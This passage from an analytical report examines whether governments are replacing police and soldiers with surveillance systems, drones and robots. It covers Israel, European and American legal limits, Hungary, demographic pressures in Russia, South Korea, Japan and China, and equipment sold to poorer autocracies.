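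Exhaustion is the better-documented problem. After nearly three years of war, the army is short of about 12,000 soldiers, including 7,500 combat troops. Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Nobody at the top really cares'*, quotes a reserve officer who said soldiers openly refuse another round of duty. The officer blamed broken families and lost livelihoods, not objections to policing Palestinians.

The army's plan for 2026 to 2030, called Hoshen, includes more robots. Levaton reports in *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* that the government told the army to plan on 350 billion shekels ($111 billion) over ten years. The plan lists twelve areas of work, starting with support for worn-out conscripts, career soldiers and reservists, with robotic and autonomous machines later in the list, next to AI and space. Egozi describes a much larger role for robots in *Hoshen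 Plan 2026-2030*. He writes that defence officials expect machines to take over reconnaissance and combat tasks under human supervision, and that robots could lead many missions within 10 to 15 years.

*Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026) reported in September that the army would set up a branch for AI and autonomous warfare. All these plans are for wars, mainly against Iran and its allies. A robot that scouts a tunnel or carries supplies could also patrol a settlement fence, but nobody has announced one that could run a checkpoint or search a house.

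The attack of 7 October also discredited the idea that technology lets an army manage with fewer people. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers*, describes the attack as the end of the "small and smart army". Four battalions guarded the Gaza border before the attack. By August 2026, 16 were on the border and inside Gaza, many of them because of the war.

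The shortage matters politically because soldiers and their families vote. Policing the West Bank takes up Israelis' time and puts them at risk, which gives them a reason to ask whether it is worthwhile. Ben Kimon's officer said the public was losing patience. If machines took over much of the guard duty, voters would have less reason to object, and the Palestinians being policed would still have no vote in Israeli elections.

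### Have the machines reduced the number of soldiers?

The number of battalions in the West Bank has more than doubled since the first turrets arrived. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army had around 11 there before October 2023, about 20 in early 2026 and 26 by late July. In late August the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a further temporary increase for the autumn holidays.

These figures are counts of battalions, which vary in size, and the army does not publish the number of soldiers. If a battalion has about 500 soldiers, the 15 added by July come to 7,500, the same as the army's shortage of combat troops. The match is partly a coincidence, because many of the added soldiers are reservists, but it shows how much the West Bank adds to the strain on the army.

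The machines may still save labour despite the increase. The army might have needed even more soldiers without them, and a few turrets and a face scanner were unlikely to offset the number of soldiers needed for a war. Comparing staffing at the Hebron checkpoints and the Al-Aroub tower before and after 2022 would be a better test, but the army has not published those figures.

The increase came about because soldiers had to respond to Palestinian attacks, settler attacks on Palestinians and the building of new settlements. Ynet's *West Bank settlements doubled during war as IDF expands forces, builds outposts* reports that armed squads of residents usually respond first to friction with Palestinians, until the army arrives. Israel has therefore filled gaps in security mainly with reservists and armed settlers. In September 2026 the army warned the government that it would struggle to protect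 the new settlements, according to the Palestine News Network.

Israel's machines are also poorly suited to stopping settler violence. In August 2026 hundreds of extremists confronted the army for nearly a week at the Palestinian village of Kusra, and the police arrested almost none of them. Zamir sent in other brigades because some of the soldiers normally stationed in the area had seemed too sympathetic to the attackers. Using machines would avoid that problem, but the databases behind Red Wolf contain no settlers, and settlers have votes and allies in the government.

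The regional commander, Avi Bluth, said in November that the army had prevented nationalist violence wherever it had many soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West Bank settler violence surges as IDF faces criticism over deployments*. He had an interest in asking for more soldiers, but nobody in the army seems to claim that cameras and turrets could replace them.

### How far Israel has got

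Israel has partly automated routine enforcement at checkpoints in Hebron. Red Wolf, a facial recognition system, can identify a Palestinian and refuse him passage without a soldier looking up his file. Soldiers still staff the checkpoints and deal with anyone who objects.

Cameras and databases help identify people for arrest, especially in East Jerusalem. Soldiers, police and undercover units make the arrests, often in raids on homes.

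Israel has gone further in using remotely operated weapons to suppress crowds than China, the Gulf monarchies, Russia or Iran are known to have gone. Its turrets and drones have fired on or gassed crowds, with a person choosing the target, but they have not replaced soldiers. *Northern West Bank in lockdown as clashes rock villages* (Mohammed, Tufaha and colleagues, 2026) reported that the army deployed troops widely when clashes spread across the West Bank in July 2026.

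## Do legal restraints keep democracies from automating enforcement?

Israel governs Palestinians who cannot vote in its elections. In most other democracies, the people the police watch can vote the government out or take it to court, so the law should restrain automated enforcement more strongly. It can limit sensing (what the police may record and match), decisions (whether a machine may impose a penalty without a human) and force (what a machine may do to a person). The limits on sensing are the most detailed but have large gaps. A quick check by an official often satisfies the limits on decisions, and few laws deal with robots that use force.

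### The European Union's ban on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to systems that identify people at a distance without their involvement, work in real time, cover a space open to the public and serve law enforcement. It does not cover a shop that scans for thieves on its own behalf.

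Police may still use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law adopting some or all of these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. Police may not arrest anyone on a match alone, and two trained people must separately confirm each match.

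These rules prohibit blanket scanning like that in Moscow's metro, but they restrict searches of recorded footage much less. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) examines this distinction. If police film a march and match faces while the marchers are still in the street, the ban applies, but if they wait until everyone has gone home, the search counts only as "high-risk" and is allowed under certain safeguards. Police in Beijing and Moscow have found many protesters by searching footage afterwards.

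Those safeguards do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Until December 2027, searches of recordings depend on national law and older data protection rules. The Act also exempts systems that a state uses only for national security, so a secret service may be able to use AI in ways the police cannot.

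The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under it. Meanwhile, some governments have used the exceptions to give their police new powers. The Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* describes a Swedish law, in force since 1 July 2026, that follows the exceptions closely and requires a permit from a prosecutor or a court. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* counts Sweden among a growing number of European states that let police use the technology. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calls the Act's safeguards vague and easy to get around. Even so, Swedish police must name a person and a serious crime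 before scanning a crowd, a requirement Russian police do not face.

### The Bridges case and its aftermath in Britain

Britain is outside the EU and has no statute specifically about police face recognition. The main limits come from a case brought by Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police scanned while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). The system compared passing faces with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match.

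In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of automatic facial recognition unlawful. The judges found that the rules left individual officers "too much discretion" over who could go on the watchlist and where the cameras could go. The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly or to meet its duty to consider discrimination. This was the first successful legal challenge to the technology (Tomlinson, 2020, *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*).

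But the Court of Appeal left open the possibility of police scanning crowds. It accepted that a police force's own policies could count as law if the force published them, so British forces fixed most of the problem by writing better policies. South Wales Police stopped using the system after the ruling and had started again by 2022.

Police use of live face recognition has grown quickly since then. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits it with 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in that time, or more than 3,000 for each arrest. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of face recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. The police also want permanent cameras in central London, according to Biometric Update's *UK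 Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

British legislation has not kept up with police use of facial recognition. The government promised a law in May 2026, but the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was still working out the details that summer. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office has admitted that an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and each force's own documents to understand the current rules. William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in his *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). His counterpart in Scotland, where police have not deployed live facial recognition, noted in *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* that Webster's legal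 role does not include overseeing how police use images.

*Bridges* delayed the police by about two years and made them publish their criteria. It probably also protected people whose faces don't match the watchlist, since the judges called the automatic deletion of their data crucial. But the deletion is a software setting that a later government could change.

### A human decision, before or after the fine

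EU law on police data forbids fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless national law allows them and gives that person at least the right to have a human intervene. A state can therefore involve a human before imposing a penalty or offer human review afterwards. Britain loosened its own rules on automated decisions in 2025 and now relies more on review afterwards.

Traffic fines use both human review and appeal. In the Netherlands, software picks out photographs of drivers who seem to be holding a phone, and an officer checks each picture before the fine goes out. In France, officers at a national centre in Rennes approve speed camera fines in bulk with an electronic signature. French drivers can appeal, but they usually have to pay a deposit first.

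A right to appeal protects only the people who use it. Suppose a system sends out a million fines a year and 2 percent are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly fined appeals, officials will correct 2,000 mistakes, and 18,000 innocent people will pay because paying is less trouble than appealing. The state can therefore respect everyone's right to a human decision while automating almost all of the decisions.

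Michigan went further from 2013 to 2015, when it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits, often without any official looking at the case. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It sent many of the notices to online accounts that people no longer checked. A later review of about 22,000 cases decided by the computer alone found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after the automated accusations stopped.

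On paper, these protections resemble China's requirement that officers check camera evidence before they impose a penalty, but people in Michigan could sue the state and win. Such lawsuits are a real restraint, but a slow one. A settlement seven years later would do little to deter a government that needed the system for only one summer.

### Dallas, San Francisco and the laws on armed machines

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas and then hid in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, drove the robot close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. Johnson was the first person American police were known to have killed with a robot.

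No law specifically allowed the officers to use a robot for deadly force, but none forbade it. American police may use deadly force against someone who poses an immediate threat to life, and the rule is the same for a rifle or a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers.

San Francisco considered in advance whether police could use robots to kill, because a 2021 California law requires police to get local approval for military equipment. A member of the city's governing board proposed a sentence barring robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced it with wording that let robots kill when lives were at risk and officers had no better option. On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. After a week of protests and national attention, it voted to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The police had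 never owned armed robots, but they had wanted permission to do what Dallas had done.

State laws mostly concern drones:

| State | Rule for police drones |
|---|---|
| Illinois | No weapons of any kind, including tear gas |
| Minnesota | No weapons, and generally no filming of protests without a warrant |
| Maine and Virginia | No weaponised drones |
| North Dakota | No lethal weapons, which leaves room for tear gas and stun guns |

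Few states have comparable rules for ground robots, so what the Dallas police did would still be legal in most of the country. Lawmakers in New York and Massachusetts have proposed bans on armed robots. Tokson (2025), a law professor, suggests in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that courts should act instead. He would never let a robot kill to protect itself, since it is property, and would normally require a person to direct any deadly force. He would also restrict robots' non-lethal force, because the fear and confusion that often excuse an officer's mistakes don't apply to machines.

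A 2024 case in Texas shows why non-lethal force matters. A man locked himself in a hotel room and fired repeatedly at officers, who sent in a bomb disposal robot. He shot at the robot and covered it with a sheet, but it removed the sheet, released tear gas and pinned him down (Becher, 2025, *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*). This is the closest to an arrest by machine of the incidents considered so far in any country. But an operator was driving the robot, the man was trapped in a small room full of gas, and officers still had to take him into custody.

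In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones onto farmers marching towards Delhi. India holds competitive elections, though V-Dem no longer classes it as a democracy.

### Drones and patrol robots

American police have automated more of the first response to a call than of what follows. In Chula Vista, California, the police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A pilot at headquarters launches the drone from a rooftop, and it often arrives before any officer. By the department's count, the drones have answered more than 20,000 calls, and in about one in five the pilot could see that no officer needed to go. In that small share of police work, drones have replaced officers on the street, although a pilot still flies them. Hundreds of American police forces have started or planned similar programmes, helped by faster federal approval for flights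 beyond the pilot's sight. London's police began a trial in Islington in late 2025.

Patrol robots have done less well. New York's police tried the K5, a wheeled robot about five feet tall and 400 pounds, in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It cost about $9 an hour to lease, less than the minimum wage, but it could not climb stairs and officers had to accompany it. The police withdrew it after a few months. Tokson reports that about a dozen other departments use the same model. New York's police also have two robot dogs that can open doors, and use them for jobs such as inspecting suspicious packages.

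### Data systems for immigration enforcement

The United States' most ambitious system for finding people is used for immigration enforcement, and many of the people it targets cannot vote. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants, gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and scores how likely each person is to live at the address listed.

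ICE officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a face and searches government databases. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said agency officials had told the committee that a match could outweigh a birth certificate. If officers follow that rule, the app's results effectively determine who is treated as a citizen, and officers no longer check those results as they are supposed to.

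Courts and states have objected to data sharing, but often only after the data had been shared. In August 2025 the IRS gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. A federal judge ruled in November that this broke tax confidentiality law, though an appeals court sided with the government in a related case. Illinois forbids sharing number-plate data for immigration enforcement, but state officials found in 2025 that Flock Safety, which runs plate readers for thousands of local police forces, had given federal border officials access to Illinois data. Sania and colleagues argue that such fragmented systems escape scrutiny because responsibility is spread among many companies and agencies. A city council that approves a few cameras to find stolen cars may not realise it is joining a national network.

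None of this has reduced the need for people. ICE said in January 2026 that it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in under a year. Better data gave ICE more addresses to visit, and Congress paid for more officers to do it.

### Hungary changes the law in a day

Hungary is the clearest test of whether legal limits hold when a government wants to remove them. In March 2025 its parliament, which Viktor Orbán's party controlled, effectively banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition for any petty offence, including jaywalking. It passed the changes within 24 hours and without public consultation, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025). eucrim's *Hungary* reports that people who joined a banned march risked a fine of up to €500.

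The government could move so fast because the face recognition system already existed. A 2015 law had set up a national register of face images from identity cards, passports and driving licences. Police submit a still image, the software returns codes for the five closest matches, and an officer chooses among them. Simon and colleagues, who work for civil liberties groups, argue that police could do this during a march and that it therefore breaks the EU ban. They inferred this from the text of the law and had asked the police to confirm it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and that Hungary would be the "first big test" of the Act.

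The EU did not stop it in time. Budapest Pride went ahead that June despite the ban, and people saw face recognition vans there, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the civil liberties organisation ECNL. ECNL puts the crowd at 200,000 to 300,000, a record. The police later announced they would not pursue the marchers. Fining even 200,000 people €500 each would have meant €100 million in fines and potentially 200,000 appeals, less than a year before an election. As with Iran's dress code, software could identify people much faster than the government was willing to punish them.

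Orbán lost that election in April 2026, after 16 years in power. In June prosecutors dropped charges against Budapest's mayor for organising the march (Daily Maverick's *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* (2026)). The police allowed that month's Pride, but rules that could be used against marchers were still in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). In October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law on which the ban relied (Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026); Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026)). The face recognition power is in a separate act. The new government was elected to undo Orbán's work but did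 not make repealing that power its first priority, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed it.

### Would an authoritarian government inherit a ready system?

People who trust legal restraint can point to a good record of delaying automated enforcement. Swedish police waited years for live face recognition and then got it with conditions. San Francisco has no armed robots. Courts made British police publish their rules. Delay also changes what companies build, since manufacturers that want to sell in Europe have a reason to include data deletion, logs and human checks.

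Tokson replies that the system matters more than the rules for its current use, because an elected leader who turned against democracy would need far fewer people to control an automated police force than an ordinary one. He cites South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff and politicians blocked the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier backed off when an opposition spokeswoman grabbed his rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed, a question that would not have shamed a robot.

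Tokson also describes a danger that could arise under existing law. Cameras that catch every minor offence would give police a legal reason to arrest almost anyone, since American law allows arrest even for trivial offences. A government could then arrest its critics for jaywalking and ignore everyone else who jaywalks.

An elected government can lift a legal protection quickly, as the United States did during its war with Japan. Census law had kept personal answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in March 1942. The Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans for internment, although the census had not been designed for that purpose.

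This history supports Tokson more on data than on robots. A national face register takes years to build, so a government that inherits one gains a lot, as Orbán's did from the 2015 law. But a government can buy thousands of drones within months, so a democracy that refuses to own armed drones today would not delay a future autocrat for very long. The delay might still be long enough to matter in a crisis like South Korea's, which was over in about six hours.

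Rules against building a system therefore protect people better than rules about using it. If the police never store the faces of passers-by, no later government can search them, whereas a rule limiting searches to serious crimes can be repealed in a day. But the stronger kind of rule also deprives police of a tool for finding murderers and missing children, which is why few governments choose it.

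The division of American policing among about 18,000 agencies is also a restraint, because a president can't command most of them directly. ICE is the exception because it is federal, large and already connected to national databases. For anyone worried about a later government inheriting an automated system, ICE is probably a greater concern than New York's robot dogs.

### Unions, budgets and public opinion

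Police unions could slow the replacement of officers by machines, though they have had little to fight so far. Their record suggests they would defend paid work. When Massachusetts began letting civilians direct traffic at roadworks in 2008, police unions protested and many towns kept using officers. Unions also dislike machines that watch their members. Boston's patrol officers went to court in 2016 to stop a trial of body cameras, and lost. Unions have less reason to oppose robots that enter dangerous buildings ahead of officers.

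Budgets can discourage automation or encourage it. A robot that needs an officer to look after it, like New York's K5, adds to the wage bill, but a drone that goes in place of a patrol car can save money. Police forces that struggle to recruit have a further reason to buy drones.

Public opinion has stopped some projects quickly but not for long. New York's police gave up their first robot dog in 2021 after an outcry, and a new mayor brought the machines back in 2023. Fifteen months after the row over lethal robots, San Francisco's voters approved a measure that made it easier for police to use drones and try new surveillance technology. Voters seem to dislike machines that look threatening more than databases they never see. If so, public opinion restrains the use of force more than it restrains surveillance, and fear of crime can weaken that restraint.

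### How far democracies have got

Much of Europe has automated most routine enforcement of traffic offences with cameras and software, while keeping a brief human check or a right to appeal.

British police use live face recognition to find people, and American police use plate readers, drones and face matching, but officers make the arrests. A robot pinned a man in Texas, but a person was controlling it remotely and the conditions were unusually favourable.

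Democracies rely on officers to suppress crowds, and none is known to have dispersed a protest with machines alone. Israel and India have dropped tear gas from drones, while several American states forbid police drones from carrying weapons.

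## Do ageing populations and police shortages push states towards machines?

Although the law slows police automation in many democracies, a shortage of people could speed it up. Countries with ageing workforces install more factory robots. But police forces short of recruits have so far mostly raised pay, relaxed hiring standards, or left posts empty.

### Ageing and factory robots

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared ageing with the yearly increase in industrial robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. The 2025 figures were forecasts, which they used because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a company buying one has to think about its future workforce.

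A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers over the period, when the average country added about three. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries, and about half of the gap between Germany and the United States.

Robot adoption could instead have caused ageing, for instance if jobs lost to robots kept young immigrants away. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, because parents did not have robots in mind when deciding whether to have children. They found that ageing had a slightly larger effect on robot adoption. Ageing before 1990 did not predict later adoption, which fits the idea that companies respond to current and upcoming labour shortages.

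Their explanation is that younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so their wages rise when they become scarce. In the model, a company automates a task when W/A is greater than P, where W is the wage, A is a worker's output relative to a machine's, and P is the cost of the machine. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and does twice as much as a machine that costs $25,000 a year. Paying a person to do the machine's amount of work then costs $20,000, so the company keeps the worker. If a shortage raises the wage to $60,000, the same work costs $30,000 and the company buys the machine.

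### Why police forces may respond differently

Patrols and riot duty also need fit, fairly young people, so ageing could have the same effect on the police. But in the model, machines can replace workers only in tasks they can already do. Machines can do many of the tasks in a car factory, but they cannot yet reliably make an arrest.

Staff shortages also put less pressure on a police force to automate than on a factory. A factory that cannot fill its jobs loses sales, while a ministry that leaves a fifth of its police posts empty saves on wages and the public bears most of the harm. Because governments set police pay, a shortage may never raise it enough to make machines look cheap.

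Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on imports of computers, which, along with cameras and software, make up much of police automation. Their computer category is so broad, however, that this result is weak evidence about face recognition. They also left out Russia and Japan because the way robots were counted there had changed, and Iran, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they had few robots and many immigrants. Their results therefore come mostly from countries other than the autocracies where replacing enforcers would matter most.

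### Russia's empty posts

Interior minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev said Russia was short of 212,000 police officers in 2025. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that 80,000 officers left that year and the ministry hired 58,000. The shortage had been 152,000 in May 2024, when Kolokoltsev told parliament that his ministry could not "print money or raise salaries" (Kizilov, 2024, *Russia's Interior Ministry complains of shortfall of 150,000 police officers*). Meduza (2023) reported that the ministry had just over 922,000 authorised posts and would add 16,000 by 2025, so more than a fifth of its posts were probably empty in 2025.

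Part of the shortage comes from how many police Russia wants. Even without those 212,000 people, the ministry would have about 500 staff per 100,000 residents. England and Wales have about 380, based on the total in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026).

Recruitment has become harder partly because about half as many Russians were born in 1999 as in 1987. But the war in Ukraine probably matters more, since the army and the arms factories compete for the same men and often pay them better. Kolokoltsev blames low salaries and heavy workloads.

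In Russia, the main result has been unfilled posts. Patrol units were 31 percent short by one ministry count, and a deputy minister put the shortage in some departments at 40 percent (The Moscow Times' *'Officers Are Resigning Every Day'* (2026)). The government has promised better pay, and Vladimir Putin has told the police to recruit war veterans.

Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *Shortage of the Police in russia Is Worsening* (2025) that standards have also fallen. A second report from the service, *While putin Is Expanding the army, russians Remain Unprotected Against Crime* (2026), describes a plan to let civilian employees work as patrol officers after a short course. The service is hardly a neutral source on Russia, but its figure for vacancies in late 2025 matched one that Kolokoltsev had given.

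Russia extended its face recognition system, Sfera, to more regions during these years. But each match gives officers another person to detain, so the police could end up needing more officers.

### South Korea's border and its riot police

South Korea is the best example of a shrinking population pushing a state towards machines. Its armed forces shrank by 20 percent in six years, to 450,000, largely because fewer men reached conscription age (Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025)). The army took in 220,000 conscripts in 2025 and may soon get only about 160,000 a year (The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026)).

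In spring 2026 the defence ministry announced that it would cut troops at guard posts near the North Korean border from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. AI surveillance would replace many of them, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The 73 percent cut is much steeper than the expected fall in conscripts, so the ministry seems to be counting on machines to free soldiers for other work.

Guarding this border is unusually easy to automate because hardly anyone is allowed there, so a sensor that detects a person has usually found something worth checking. The ministry still plans to have mobile units of soldiers respond. It is also considering robots for surveillance and logistics (Shin (2026), in *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*), while the army wants them for maintenance and medical support (Hwang (2026), in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*).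 These plans are for defence against a foreign army and have no role in policing South Koreans.

The government has used older remedies too. It raised conscript sergeants' pay about sevenfold between 2017 and 2025 and began accepting heavier recruits. It also disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*.

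South Korea's riot police are a more direct test of how a shortage of young men affects internal security. Young men could once serve in the police instead of the army, and many spent their service controlling protests. The government phased out this force of about 25,000 by 2023 because the army needed the men. It replaced them with a smaller number of career police officers rather than machines.

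### Japan's police recruitment crisis

Japan has one of the world's oldest populations and a large robot industry, so its police ought to be early buyers of machines. They also have trouble recruiting. Jiji Press's *Japan Police Academy Rules to Become Easier* (2026) reported that about 43,000 people took police entrance exams in the 2024 fiscal year, or 3.5 for each place. Both figures had nearly halved since 2015.

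Ageing explains only part of Japan's police shortage. In an emergency recruitment plan issued in April 2026, the National Police Agency noted that the number of candidates had fallen much faster than the population aged 15 to 34. More of those who pass also turn the job down, often for another employer. The agency expects retirements to keep rising for more than a decade, because officers in their early forties are an especially large group.

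Its plan is mainly to make the job more attractive. It proposes looser rules on smartphones and hairstyles at police academies, better housing and allowances, publicity through anime, and polo shirts for hot weather. Candidates would no longer need to study specially for the exam. Chiba prefecture, next to Tokyo, had already proposed accepting recruits up to age 34. Tokyo's police are combining shifts at neighbouring stations, and the national agency wants to review the small police boxes found in most neighbourhoods.

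Automation comes later in Japan's plans. In a companion paper, the National Police Agency acknowledges that traffic enforcement still depends heavily on officers seeing offences themselves. By March 2027, the agency hopes to settle its approach to vehicle-mounted cameras that detect speeding and tailgating, and it hopes to create a framework for a national drone unit a year or two after that. It treats automating other traffic enforcement as a longer-term research question. Japan is therefore behind China even in routine enforcement, despite a much greater shortage of recruits.

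The armed forces' experience suggests that Japan can still find recruits if it offers better terms. After the government raised allowances, they hired 11,177 people in the 2025 fiscal year, almost 15 percent more than the year before (Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026)). Some of those recruits may otherwise have joined the police.

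### Britain and the United States

Police forces in England and Wales lack money more than recruits. The Home Office counted 145,886 officers in March 2026, 0.4 percent fewer than a year earlier. London lost about 1,800 officers, while 34 of the 43 forces grew. In January, police chiefs warned that many forces could not afford their current staff (Jacques (2026), in *NPCC warns forces facing funding challenge to maintain workforce numbers*).

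Roads policing looks more like a case of replacement, since cameras now catch most speeding drivers. The number of dedicated roads officers fell from 5,005 to 3,765 in ten years, according to Police Professional's *Traffic officer numbers fall to lowest level in at least a decade* (2026). But cameras were in use long before this decline, and London's police have considered closing their roads unit to save money, so cameras may have made the cuts easier without causing them.

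American police were short of officers after 2020 and then largely recovered. Staffing in January 2024 was 4.9 percent lower than four years earlier, according to a survey by the Police Executive Research Forum (2024), an association of police leaders. By January 2026 it was slightly above its 2022 level (Police Executive Research Forum, 2026). The nearly 200 agencies in the latest survey hired 12,007 officers in 2025, up from 8,541 in 2021, and resignations fell (*New FBI Data Shows Large Police Departments Are Growing Again*).

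Some departments lowered their hiring standards to rebuild their staffing. New York, for example, cut the college credits it requires from 60 to 24 in 2025. Police drones spread both while staffing was falling and while it was recovering, so the shortage can't be the only reason departments bought them.

### China's crowded exams

China has put more robots into police work than Japan or Russia, and it has no obvious shortage of recruits. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil service exam for 2026 for some 38,000 jobs, or 98 candidates for each job, compared with 3.5 in Japan's police exams. Most Chinese police recruits take provincial exams instead, but the national figure reflects demand for secure government jobs when youth unemployment is high.

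The number of 18-year-olds in China will halve between 2034 and 2041, because births fell from nearly 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023. Even then, the police should be able to find enough recruits. If officers serve for 30 years, a force of 2 million needs about 67,000 recruits a year, which is less than 1 percent of 9 million 18-year-olds. South Korea's army is in a much worse position because it already drafts most young men.

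If a robot bought in 2026 lasted as long as a factory robot, it would also be near the end of its working life before the fall had gone far. A future shortage is therefore a weak explanation for Hangzhou's robot traffic police. Ageing may have helped indirectly, by giving the government a reason to support the robot industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries use, develop and export more automation technology, which police anywhere can buy.

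### Recruits and loyal recruits

Vacancy figures don't show whether a ruler trusts the people already in the force. Any government can run short of recruits, and it can usually find more by raising pay. The risk that a fully staffed police force might not fire on a crowd mainly concerns autocrats. The Gulf monarchies hired foreigners partly to avoid that risk, whereas Israel's shortage is mostly due to exhaustion among its soldiers.

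A shortage of recruits can make it harder to find loyal ones. Chinese recruiters have 98 candidates for each job, so they can check applicants' politics and relatives and reject anyone who looks suspect. Russian recruiters have far less choice. The veterans Putin wants to recruit are used to violence, which might make them useful against a crowd, but some will have come home angry at the government that sent them to war.

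Russia's vacancies also pose little threat to Putin because they are in the interior ministry, while the separate National Guard would face a mass protest. A ruler can keep riot troops at full strength even if neighbourhoods go without patrols for years, though the National Guard does not publish comparable figures.

Few states both need machines for policing and are free to use them. South Korea and Japan have severe police shortages and strong robot industries, but their courts and elections would restrain an automated police force. Russia has a police shortage and few legal limits, but it is using its money and machines on the war in Ukraine. China has the industry and the legal freedom, but it also has plenty of police applicants, so if the government began buying large numbers of machines for crowd suppression, a shortage of recruits could hardly be the reason.

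## Can poorer autocracies buy automated enforcement abroad?

Many poorer autocracies are short of police and have courts that would not stop a ruler from replacing officers with machines. They lack China's industry and the Gulf's money, but they can import cameras, drones and tracking software, often on credit. Uganda's experience suggests that keeping the equipment working is harder than buying it.

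### What is on the market

The prices in this table are approximate, and most are list prices from between 2020 and 2025.

| Product | Some of the sellers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Safe city system | Huawei (China), Bosch (Germany) | $126 million for Uganda's |
| Face recognition software | CloudWalk (China), NtechLab (Russia), Corsight (Israel) | Rarely published |
| Police drone with a thermal camera | DJI (China), Skydio (US) | $5,000 to $20,000 |
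| Robot dog | Unitree (China), Boston Dynamics (US) | $1,600 for Unitree's smallest, $75,000 for Spot |
| Drone that fires pepper balls | Desert Wolf (South Africa) | $46,000 in 2014 |
| Armed drone | Baykar (Turkey), AVIC (China) | About $5 million for Baykar's TB2 |

Cheap labour gives poor governments little financial reason to buy robots. A Ugandan police constable earns roughly $130 a month, so a $56,000 Chinese humanoid would cost about 36 years of that pay. Camera systems are a more sensible purchase because they can watch a junction all night and search a week of footage, which a constable can't do.

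Autocracies also supply each other. The Insider reports that Russia shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Iran build its own version of SORM, the system the FSB uses to intercept calls and messages. NtechLab's face recognition software has also turned up in Iran.

Turkey mainly supplies armed drones. Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso have bought its TB2 and used it against rebels, and their air strikes have also killed many civilians. The TB2 drops small guided bombs, so it could stop a rebel convoy, but it could clear a crowd from a street only by killing people.

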